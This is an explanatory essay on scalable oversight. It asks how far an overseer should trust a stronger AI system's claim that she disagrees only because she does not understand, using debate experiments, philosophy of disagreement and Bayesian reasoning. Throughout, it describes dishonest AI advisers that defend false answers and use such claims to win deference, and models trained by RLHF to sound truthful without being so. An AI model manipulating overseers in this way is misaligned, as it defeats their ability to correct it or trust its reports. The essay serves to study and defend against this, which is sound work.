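# How overseers should treat a stronger system's claim that they lack understanding

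## What a system claims when it says the overseer does not understand

An incomprehension claim is a stronger AI system's statement that its overseer disagrees with it because the overseer does not understand. An overseer is a person or weaker AI model that has to accept or reject what the stronger system says or proposes. "Stronger" means only that the system knows more or reasons better about the matter at hand. A model that plans a chemical synthesis better than any chemist, for example, may still know less than its user about what the compound is for.

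How to treat such claims is a question within scalable oversight, the search for methods that let overseers supervise systems more capable than themselves. The term's meaning has shifted over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition that focuses on the limited supply of human oversight and a 2022 definition that focuses on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. More time could be enough for an overseer who is merely busy, but it might not help one whom the system outclasses. A system can plausibly attribute the outclassed overseer's objections to a lack of understanding. The paper also notes that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so most knowledge about it comes from theory and experiments.

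The problem can already arise when developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs that rate well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches the model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. A rater who drops an objection when the model says "you have misunderstood" rewards the model for saying so, whether or not it is true.

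*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises, but does not settle, the question of what a human overseer should do when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to the overseer to be misbehaving. The system may be misbehaving, or the overseer may not understand why its behavior is right. The system could claim that the overseer does not understand in either case.

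### Judges, debaters and consultants

Experimenters call the overseer the judge because the overseer decides which answer is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort the judge's tasks by how much a person can do. People can perform some tasks themselves. There are others they can't perform but can recognize when done well, such as a backflip by a robot with unnatural controls. With harder tasks, a person may be unable to judge even an answer that comes with an explanation, because the behavior is too hard to understand without help or the flaw is too subtle to spot.

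Irving and colleagues propose debate for tasks of this last kind. Two equally capable systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each does best by exposing the other's mistakes. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

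"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. At this point the judge may think Bali is obviously right, having forgotten that a passport is needed. The first debater replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and now Alaska may look right to a judge who has never heard of expedited service. The second then points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because a judge can feel certain while missing a decisive fact, the debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels able to decide sooner.

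In a consultancy, a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question the consultant. In the version that Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, the consultant is assigned the right or wrong answer at random. They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, but it also resembles ordinary use. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A claim that the judge does not understand can sway the judge more easily in a consultancy than in a debate, because there is no opponent to answer that the judge understood perfectly well.

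### Ice with a bubble in it

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which human debaters stood in for capable AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the team tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, then settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because these require concepts unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. The team wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right. They aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

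In one of the puzzles, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside is floating in water. When the cube melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. *Floating Ice*, from the University of Illinois Physics Van, explains why for ordinary ice, with reasoning that goes back to Archimedes. A floating object displaces its own weight of liquid, and melting does not change the weight of the ice. A cube containing 90 grams of ice displaces 90 grams of water, which is 90 cubic centimeters. When the ice melts, it becomes 90 cubic centimeters of water and exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The bubble makes no difference worth measuring because it adds almost no weight. Without it, the ice has a volume of about 98 cubic centimeters, so 8 are above the water. A bubble of 20 cubic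 centimeters increases the cube's volume to 118, but 90 are still below the surface and the other 28 are above it. When the cube melts, the air escapes without adding to the water.

People find this hard even without the bubble. In lecture slides from the University of Illinois' *Physics 101*, students' answers to the plain version split 55, 17 and 29 percent across the three options, so at least about 45 percent were wrong, whichever option was correct. An adviser who tells a doubting judge "you don't understand buoyancy" therefore has a fair chance of being right, even knowing nothing else about her.

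### Three ways of not understanding

That remark could mean several things, and they call for different replies.

The judge may lack facts that the system has, which is an information gap. If nobody has told her that the cube floats freely, she may picture it resting on the bottom of a shallow dish, where the melting ice really would raise the water. She then reasons soundly from a wrong picture. Most early debate experiments built this sort of gap on purpose. Michael and colleagues, for example, used science fiction stories that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only short quotations. They found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

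People may not notice that they lack a fact, because they may hold a false belief in its place. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed. If told that American policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market in supersonic flight, this person will tend to reject the claim and will seem to have a good reason.

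In an ability gap, the judge has the facts but cannot follow the reasoning or the concepts. She knows that the cube floats, what it weighs and that it holds a bubble, but still cannot work out the water level from the weight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) separates the two gaps. In some of its tasks the debaters see an article that the judge does not, while in others everyone sees the same question but differs in skill and reasoning. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence, because a method that reveals hidden facts may do little for a judge who cannot use them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only privileged access to a text, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to gaps in reasoning. Carro and colleagues take a broader approach and choose debaters that outperform their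 judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argues, and weaker models or people without expertise in the subject decide.

Or the judge may have misread what somebody said. For example, she may know the physics but take "the water level" to mean how high the water comes up the side of the ice. Michael and colleagues examined mistaken verdicts and attributed 17% of those in debates and 4% of those in consultancies at least partly to the judge misreading or misinterpreting the question. The system can also misread the overseer. It may answer an objection the overseer never made, then report that the overseer is confused when the system itself has misunderstood.

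An honest system can usually correct a misreading by restating the point, and fill an information gap by supplying the missing fact, preferably from a source the overseer can inspect. An ability gap may remain however much the system explains. This makes it the most convenient gap for a dishonest system to claim, because failing to convince the overseer then looks like further proof that she isn't able to understand.

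### From "you don't understand" to "so accept my answer"

During a disagreement, the sentence about buoyancy also contains three claims: that the judge does not understand, that this is why she disagrees, and that she should therefore defer. A listener can easily hear them as one claim, but each can be true while the next is false.

A judge might wrongly believe that the water level will fall. She reasons that the bubble takes up room under the water, and that water will fill this room when the air escapes. But the amount of water the cube pushes aside depends on its weight, and the air weighs almost nothing.

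Suppose her adviser is honest and says that the level stays the same. She objects, and it replies that she doesn't understand buoyancy. The reply is true, and it explains the disagreement, because she would agree with the adviser if she corrected her idea about the bubble.

Suppose the same judge instead has a dishonest adviser, whose task is to defend the false answer that the water level rises. Much like one of the debaters in the experiments of Barnes and colleagues, it argues that the air was holding the ice up, so when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the water spill over. The judge objects, with the same mistaken picture of the physics as before, and the adviser gives the same reply, that she doesn't understand buoyancy. This is still true, but the adviser is now using it to defend a false answer, and it no longer explains the disagreement. If someone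 corrected her physics, she would still reject the adviser's answer, and for a better reason than before.

The overseer's ignorance might also have nothing to do with her objection. Many people who could not state Archimedes' principle have left a brimming glass of ice water on a table and found the table still dry after the ice melted. Someone who relies on that experience to reject the claim that melting ice raises the water level has the better evidence, even without knowing the theory.

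Even when the overseer's misunderstanding does cause the disagreement, it doesn't follow that she should defer. The judge facing the honest adviser should end up agreeing with it, but she doesn't need to take its word, because she can test the claim in half an hour with a glass and some ice. In other cases, the decision depends on something the overseer knows and the system does not. Michael and colleagues note that when a real user's question is ambiguous, the right reading depends on that person's situation, values and reasons for asking. For example, a system can be right about the water level but wrong that the owner of an antique cabinet should stand a full tank on it.

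People may take that further step without noticing it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, warns that inappropriate deference probably becomes more likely when human evaluators believe that a system knows more than they do. A system that says its overseers do not understand is telling them that it knows more, just as they are deciding whether to keep to their own judgment.

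### The two errors

The honest adviser and the dishonest one tell the judge the same thing, and she cannot follow either argument well enough to fault it. Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem when weaker language models served as judges. A consultant that chose for itself which answer to defend convinced them equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. The judge accepts a false answer if she gives way to the dishonest adviser, and rejects a true answer if she holds out against the honest one.

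Zhang and colleagues limit the two errors separately, calling a review certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest system with probability at least 1 − γ. A procedure is sound if it keeps δ small and complete if it keeps γ small. It is easy to achieve one without the other. An overseer who yields to every incomprehension claim will rarely reject a true answer, but she will also accept any false one from a system that has learned to make the claim. If she never accepts what she cannot follow, she avoids this problem but loses most of the answers that anyone would want a stronger system for. Adding checks can catch more false claims, but each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the system may answer clumsily or the person checking may make a mistake.

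The judge could decline to decide. Samuel Bowman, who works on debate at New York University and Anthropic, recommends something like this in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He says a judge who thinks one debater did much the better job should still stay at 50–50 if the case is incomplete. He accepts that many debates will end without an answer, as long as the answers that do emerge are right. That suits questions that can wait. But Bowman suggests that such systems might one day propose drugs for a new disease, and an overseer who withholds judgment on a good candidate is in effect rejecting it until she decides. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit in their protocol, where a review that runs out of rounds without a verdict ends in rejection.

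## When a lack of understanding really explains a disagreement

When a system tells its overseer that she doesn't understand, she has to work out whether that is why she objects. Philosophers who study disagreement between people ask what entitles you to conclude that the other person is the one who is mistaken. Their answers apply both to a system that dismisses its overseer and to an overseer who dismisses a system.

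### Reasons that do not assume the answer

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen defends a principle called Independence. When someone disagrees with you and you are deciding whether to change your opinion, Independence requires you to judge how much theirs is worth without relying on the reasoning behind your own. Otherwise you could answer any critic by saying "I am right, so you must have made a mistake", and a person with no training could dismiss every expert in a field.

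In Christensen's example, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant check in their heads, including a 20% tip. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have equally good records at this, and in past disagreements each was right half the time. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43, and even his opponents usually concede this. Even if $43 is correct, she can't use that answer to argue that her friend must have made a mistake.

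Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, describes a version of this move that looks more like a diagnosis. Someone reasons that he is right, so his critic is wrong, and that since she has the same evidence, is clever enough and has not made a careless slip, she must be biased. Ballantyne calls this the Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy and points out that it could be used against any opponent, including one who knows far more. It becomes an incomprehension claim if "biased" is replaced with "unable to understand": the system is right, and the overseer has the facts and has taken care, so she must lack the concepts. If the claim rests on nothing else, the overseer learns from it only that the system is still defending its answer.

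In the floating-ice puzzle, the honest adviser violates Independence if its only reason for saying that the judge doesn't understand buoyancy is that she thinks the level will fall and it thinks the level will stay the same. It can instead point out that many physics students get even the plain version wrong, and that she has never studied physics. She can weigh that without first settling what the water does. The judge must also follow the principle, so she can't reason that the level obviously falls and the adviser must therefore be lying. But she can point out that the adviser was wrong about several earlier puzzles whose answers she looked up, or that someone told it to defend an answer chosen at random.

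You may still use facts about your own reasoning, as long as you don't assume that the reasoning was correct. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, imagines a person who adds up some figures, checks the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, and gets 17. A friend who seems to have done the same announces 13. Two people who really check a simple sum that carefully almost never get different answers. The first person knows that she did check, so she can conclude that her friend is probably joking or was careless. She could have reasoned this way before seeing the figures, so her argument doesn't assume that 17 is correct. An overseer who has melted ice cubes in a marked glass three times and got the same result each time can defend her confidence in the same way. Facts about the other party count as well. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*,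 gives the example of a friend who is bad at splitting checks with 7s in them, on an evening when the check has three.

Independence therefore makes an information gap easier to establish than an ability gap. Christensen discusses an example from Thomas Kelly, a critic of Independence, in which someone clearly remembers having eggs for breakfast and a friend doubts it. The doubt counts for little because the friend wasn't there. Likewise, a system can point out that it has read an article the overseer hasn't, and she already knows she hasn't read it. But two weather forecasters with equally good records and the same data have no such reason to dismiss each other when they disagree about tomorrow's rain. A system that claims an ability gap needs separate evidence that it interprets the shared data better than the overseer does.

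A stronger system may well have that evidence, and then Independence counts against the overseer, just as it counts against an amateur whose proof a logician rejects. How far she should move toward the system's view depends on how much she knows about the system. Christensen suggests that people have some default entitlement to trust their own thinking, and that disagreement undermines it only to the extent that they have independent reason to think the other party reliable. A system with no track record gives the overseer little such reason. The philosopher Diego Machuca argues instead that we rarely know enough about our own standing or our opponents' for self-trust to break a tie in our favor, and he recommends suspending judgment.

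Kelly objects that whoever is right loses out by following Independence. He imagines two equally reliable people with the same evidence. One thinks a claim is 20% likely, which is what the evidence supports, and the other thinks it is 80% likely. If both move to 50%, the one who reasoned well has given up a good judgment. Christensen thinks she should move anyway, because it is not irrational to respond to evidence that turns out to be misleading. A stronger system that is right would have to move only a little, since it has other grounds for discounting the overseer, but an overseer who is right can have to move a long way if the system has a good record.

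Kelly also doubts that anyone needs a special principle, because when an expert disagrees with you, your evidence as a whole may simply no longer support your view. Christensen replies with an arithmetic example. The answer to 2.5 × (9 − 3) is 15, whatever anyone thinks. But suppose you learn that before working it out you took a drug that makes people get such problems wrong four times out of five while feeling perfectly clear-headed. Your confidence in 15 should then drop to around 20%. It is hard to see why it should drop at all if you are still allowed to count the arithmetic as evidence for your answer.

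### Trick questions

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving think that Independence is too strict. Christensen discusses their example, a multiple-choice math test on which some wrong answers are decoys. On a question about dice, C looks right to you at first, but then you notice that it counts the 2 twice, and you choose A. A friend who is just as good at these tests tells you that she chose C. It seems you can keep most of your confidence, because she probably fell for the decoy. But your reason for thinking so comes from your own work on the disputed question, which Independence requires you to set aside. Arsenault and Irving conclude that you may use that work if it helps explain how the other person went wrong.

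An honest adviser could say something similar about the floating ice. It might tell the judge, "I nearly answered that the water level falls, because I counted the bubble as if it were pushing water aside, and you have probably done the same."

This is a much better reply than "you don't understand buoyancy", and it suggests a way to test claims that someone doesn't understand. A real explanation of the disagreement identifies the specific error and shows why it is tempting, so the judge can compare the adviser's account with what she actually thought. If she never considered the bubble and only guessed that ice takes up more room than water, she knows the account doesn't fit her.

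The dishonest adviser, who argues that the level rises, could point out the same error, because the judge really is making it. So the overseer also has to check what she concludes after correcting the error. If she still rejects the system's answer, the error did not explain their disagreement.

A report of a near miss is weaker evidence that a person might make the same mistake when it comes from a system than when it comes from a friend. Arsenault and Irving's two test-takers are equally good at such questions, so one could easily make a mistake that the other almost made. A system may be prone to quite different mistakes than a person, and it can write that it nearly made a mistake whether or not it did. The students' wrong answers are better evidence of which mistakes tempt a human judge.

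Christensen denies that you can dismiss someone just because you can name her error. He changes the test so that it has as many questions where the right answer looks like a decoy as questions with a real decoy. In past disagreements of this kind, your friend has been right as often as you have. You go through the same steps, notice the same double counting and choose A, and she chooses C. You can explain her mistake as specifically as before, but now you clearly can't dismiss her. Christensen argues that you could dismiss her in the original case because, on ordinary tests, people who think a friend has chosen a decoy are usually right. That is a fact about your reasoning, and Independence allows you to use it.

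When a floating ice cube melts in fresh water, the water level stays the same. In salt water the level rises slightly, because the fresh meltwater is less dense than the salt water the cube displaced and so takes up more room. If a judge says that the level rises, an adviser might reply that the ice above the surface has misled her and that she has forgotten that a floating object displaces its own weight. The adviser has named a specific and tempting error, which may explain her answer if the water is fresh. But if the water is salty, she is right and the adviser has overlooked the difference in density.

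Both sides may also be able to name an error. Christensen imagines a test on which people often forget to carry a 1. Two friends get answers that differ by 10, and each can point to a missed carry that would produce the other's answer. It also doesn't help an amateur that she can point to the step where she thinks a logician went wrong. So an overseer who has found what looks like the system's mistake still needs to check further.

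Christensen seems to have the stronger argument, but the test is still useful. An overseer can notice if a specific diagnosis fails, either because she never took the step it names or because correcting that step leaves her answer unchanged. She can't check the claim "you don't understand" in these ways. Someone can also count how often a system's diagnoses turn out to be right, which is the sort of independent evidence Christensen asks for.

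He also separates explaining why you can disregard someone from explaining how they went wrong. Suppose you have an excellent almanac, and your friend's comes from a company that pays high-school students to ask strangers on Reddit. You can trust yours on the population of Barcelona and use it to tell your friend that his figure is wrong. But you are entitled to prefer your almanac because of how the two companies gathered their figures. Similarly, a system that has earned an overseer's trust on other grounds can tell her what she has misunderstood.

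An honest system can also fail the test. Grundmann, in *Experts*, argues that an expert need not understand why an answer is right, citing the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs. Other experts understand their subject but can't teach it. A system that can't say where the overseer went wrong may still be right, but she would need some other reason to believe it.

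### A novice and two experts

Sometimes the overseer can't use a diagnosis, as when the system points to an error in a proof she can't read. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a novice in this position who hears two experts contradict each other. She either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust her opinions enough to choose between the experts. Goldman asks whether she could still have good reason to believe one over the other, and discusses five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

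A novice has trouble using an expert's arguments because she can check only some of what the expert says. Goldman calls the statements she can check exoteric and those she can't esoteric. A novice with a kitchen scale can check that an ice cube weighs 90 grams, but the claim that it displaces its own weight of water may be esoteric to her. How well the evidence supports the conclusion may also be esoteric to her. So she can rarely see for herself that an argument is good and accept its conclusion on that basis.

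A novice may have indirect evidence from how two experts perform in a debate. If one rebuts everything the other offers and is never rebutted, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that this expert has more expertise and is therefore more likely to be right. Quick, smooth answers may also suggest mastery, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too.

This inference changes when both debaters are copies of one AI system. They have the same expertise, so a better performance can't show that one of them knows more. It is evidence for an answer only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, which Irving and colleagues assumed when they proposed debate. In a consultancy, the judge has no opponent's rebuttals to compare. Quick, smooth replies are almost no evidence in either case, because a language model can respond fluently to any objection,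 good or bad.

Copies do the most damage to agreement. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and who are intellectually his clones. A novice who knows this learns nothing more when a second follower repeats the guru's opinion, or a thousandth. Goldman shows why with probabilities. Suppose that expert X holds a view and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement strengthens the case for the view by this factor:

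P(Y agrees, given that X holds the view and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X holds the view and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate doesn't depend on whether X is right.

Copies of an AI system are close to Goldman's clones. They share their training, so a misconception in one is probably in all of them. Their answers may still differ, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Agreement among copies is then some evidence that they are right if the model gives right answers more consistently than wrong ones, but someone would have to measure this for the kind of question at issue. Without that measurement, a report that ten copies all found the overseer's objection confused adds little to one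 copy's opinion. A split among the copies would be more informative, since her doubt looks less like ignorance if some copies of the stronger system share it. Models from different companies are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, and Goldman notes that people in one field often share influences even when they don't follow one another.

According to Goldman, appraisals and credentials also rest on agreement, because authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the authorities accept. A good rating from another copy of the system is therefore no better evidence than that copy's agreement. Results on an exam that people wrote and graded are stronger evidence, but they show what a system can do, not whether it is doing it now. The same model, with the same exam results, can serve as a consultant defending either the right answer or the wrong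 one.

A novice can often find out whether an expert has interests that could bias her. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. According to Ballantyne, a fair accusation of bias needs a factor that tends to distort judgments of this kind, reason to think it applies to this person, and no known factor that counteracts it. You can usually discount a father's opinion of his son's playing at a music contest, but perhaps not if he judges such contests professionally and has trained himself to avoid favoritism. An overseer can make this kind of case against a system without following its argument, for example if she knows that its training rewarded it for winning people's approval. She can't expect to find the bias by comparing copies of the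 system, since they probably all have it. Goldman sees the same difficulty with a bias shared by a whole profession.

Of the five kinds of evidence, only track records become more useful when a system can be copied. Goldman thinks they may be a novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can check now can become one that anyone can check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such things right must know something that novices don't. Goldman admits that jurors can't collect the track records of the expert witnesses in a trial. An overseer, however, can put hundreds of questions with known answers to one copy of a system, and the results apply to every copy of the same version that works under the same conditions. When a system claims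 that people don't understand something, the most relevant record is how often people really had misunderstood when it made that claim before.

### Whether choosing an expert takes expertise

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), Levy (2024) argues that Goldman's sources can't help novices who are truly at a loss about whom to trust, because using the sources well takes expertise. He agrees that they are relevant and that people use them.

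He expects well-prepared debaters to look better than genuine experts who lack their skill, so performance in a debate is a poor guide to expertise. Agreement among experts matters only if they are independent enough of one another. But all scientists rely on colleagues, and how much they should do so varies by field, so an outsider can't tell healthy reliance from groupthink. A novice who turns to other experts' appraisals has to decide which appraisers to trust. Both sides also make accusations of bias, and the novice can't easily tell whose incentives distort their judgment more.

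A subtler problem with track records is that a good result doesn't always show that the advice behind it was right. Levy points out that you can tell whether your new brake pads work, but not whether the mechanic was right that you needed them. He also says he can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But a fluent wrong answer is harder to spot, and an overseer's situation is usually closer to the brake pad case. If she objects to a system's design for a program, gives way when told she doesn't understand it, and then finds that the program runs, she still doesn't know whether her objection was mistaken.

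Levy compares novices who try to settle such disputes to epistemic trespassers, experts who pass judgment on a field outside their own. A specialist in the evolution of viruses usually can't say whether a lockdown does more good than harm, and Levy sees no reason to expect better from someone with no expertise. He thinks people actually come to trust those endorsed by the sources they already trust, whether they are good universities and journals or bad sources.

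One could reply that choosing between two answers takes less knowledge than finding one. Levy allows that this may be true, because a novice can build on what both experts accept. That helps the judge of a debate somewhat, but it doesn't help an overseer who has only one adviser. A reviewer of Levy's article suggested that novices could check whether an expert has a long line of training and citation behind them. Levy answers that this exposes cranks but not sophisticated imitators, who can find people with real credentials to support them. His answer seems even stronger for language models, which can imitate an expert's manner in almost any field.

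Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A programmer who reviews a system's cryptographic code may be well placed to question parts of it, provided she knows which parts to leave to a cryptographer.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, argues that people who can't tell good objections from bad ones can't tell adequate responses from obfuscation either. An overseer therefore gains little from watching the system answer her objections. He suggests that novices can rely instead on a thought like "if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now". This works if experts take up good objections and change their minds when they should, and if news of the change would reach the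 novice. It works well for melting ice, which physics teachers have discussed for generations, but not for small details or obscure subjects, such as the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. An overseer can't learn much this way about her objection to a plan that the system wrote this morning and nobody else has read.

Levy takes many of his cases from long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which people with money and credentials work to confuse outsiders. He remarks that if track records could settle these disputes, they would usually have done so already. An overseer's disagreement with a system is often new, and unlike the public, she can choose the questions, withhold the answers until the system has committed to its own, and repeat the test as often as she likes. Where the answers become plain to anyone, as they do when ice melts in a glass, this takes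 patience more than expertise. Levy's objection applies again when she wants to rely on the record for other questions. Judging whether a system that is reliable about floating ice is also reliable about the stability of ships takes some knowledge of physics.

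## What the bare claim is worth as evidence, and when it should change a decision

Often the overseer has no track record to consult, and the system says only that she doesn't understand, without naming a specific error she could check. The claim is still evidence, because the system could have said something else. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change her beliefs.

The rule is simplest with odds. If the overseer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the system is right, the odds are 7 to 3. On hearing the claim, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the system would make the claim if it were right with how often it would make it if it were wrong:

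odds that the system is right after the claim = odds before × P(claim, given that the system is right) ÷ P(claim, given that the system is wrong)

Suppose an overseer and a system disagreed on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the system turned out to be right on 700 of them. Here are three ways the system might have used the claim "you don't understand" in those disagreements.

| How often the system makes the claim | Claims when right (of 700) | Claims when wrong (of 300) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is right, given the claim |
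|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often, right or wrong | 280 | 120 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Four times as often when right | 280 | 30 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Half as often when right | 140 | 120 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

The overseer should ignore the claim when the first system makes it. The second system is right in 280 of the 310 cases where it makes the claim, which raises the odds that it is right from 7:3 to 28:3. The third system makes the claim mainly when it has no better argument, so the odds drop to 7:6. The overseer should also notice when the second system doesn't make the claim, because it is right in only 420 of those 690 disagreements, or 61%.

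If every adviser in the floating-ice puzzle, honest or dishonest, told a doubting judge that she doesn't understand buoyancy, the remark's likelihood ratio would be 1, whether or not it was true.

A system may make the bare claim more often when it is wrong, because a system that is right can often offer something better, such as a source. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a salesman who can hold back facts about a product but can't fake them. Buyers should assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, because he would have mentioned it if it were good. An overseer can reason similarly about an information gap, since a system that has the missing fact can usually supply it. She has less reason to be suspicious about an ability gap, because the system may be right and have nothing to offer that she could follow.

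She also has to avoid counting the claim twice. Many systems repeat themselves whenever they meet resistance. If a system does this equally often whether it is right or wrong, only the first claim counts as evidence. An overseer who multiplied her odds by 4 each time would raise her probability from 0.70 to more than 0.99 after hearing the same sentence three times.

### Talk that costs nothing

These ratios describe how a system behaves, and a system that benefits from being believed has a reason to behave differently. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker when the speaker faces no direct penalty for anything they say, the listener can't check it, and the two want different things.

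In their best-known example, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends the receiver a message about it. The receiver then picks a number and wants it to match the true one, while the sender wants it to be higher than the true one by a fixed amount. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate by that amount. The receiver would learn to subtract it, and the sender would exaggerate more.

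Only vague messages can be credible here. If the sender wants the receiver to pick a number 0.1 above the true one, it can credibly convey at most whether the true number is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to pick 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so it has no preference between the two messages. It would prefer to say "low" if it saw a lower number and "high" if it saw a higher one. With a bias of only 0.01, the sender can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges, but with a bias of 0.25 or more, it can't credibly convey anything.

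Suppose an overseer must accept or reject an answer, and the system's goal is for her to accept it whether or not it is right. If claiming that she lacks understanding made her more likely to accept, the system would make that claim in both cases. The claim's likelihood ratio would then be 1, so it would give her no reason to be more likely to accept. If she and the system both take this into account, the claim can't persuade her.

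But if the system wants her to accept only right answers, it has no reason to mislead her. The overseer usually can't tell which kind of system she has. Suppose she is 75% sure that it is honest. Suppose also that an honest system makes the claim exactly when it is right, and a dishonest one always makes it. She is then certain to hear the claim if the system is right, and has a 25% chance of hearing it if the system is wrong, since only a dishonest system would make a wrong claim. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, as in the second row of the table.

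That calculation favors the system because it assumes that an honest system knows when it is wrong. An honest but mistaken system will also tend to think that the overseer has misunderstood, and will say so. For the claim to be good evidence, the system must therefore be both honest and good at recognizing its own mistakes.

Language models don't necessarily work out the best thing to say in the way Crawford and Sobel assume. Training shapes their habits, and a model may be truthful even when a lie would be rewarded. But training that rewards the claim whenever raters defer to it can, over time, produce much the same behavior as calculation would. Suppose developers find that a model makes the claim four times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. If raters of the next model accept more answers because of this finding, training will reward that model more often for making the claim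 when it is wrong. The developers would therefore have to measure the ratio again for each new version.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

The starting probability matters at least as much as the ratio. It is the probability that the system is right when it and its overseer disagree, because incomprehension claims come up only then. The system's overall accuracy is a different figure, since it also covers the many questions on which they agree.

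Suppose a system answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an overseer answers 79% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, only the system will be right on about 189, and only the overseer on about 79, so the system is right in about 70% of their disagreements. If the overseer instead answers 95% correctly, the same system is right in only 32% of disagreements, because the overseer is now the more accurate of the two.

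Overseers are still better in some fields, including parts of AI research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals that a model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. From these scores, the study selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had rated one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The paper estimates that other researchers' scores would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

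If the researchers' choices are correct and the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, Fable 5 would be right in about 31% of its disagreements with a researcher like these, and so would not be the stronger system in this field. A claim that the researcher doesn't understand, with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise this to 64%, which is still lower than the 70% in the first example before the system had made any claim.

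The 31% is a rough figure. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model had written little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time and resources.

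An overseer can't assume that a model will be better at this because it is better at other things. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance. Almost every model they tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could account for its result.

The research group Epoch AI gets similar results from its everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that prefers its own output to a person's better work will tend to treat a sound objection as a mistake, and it may sincerely tell an overseer who is right that she doesn't understand.

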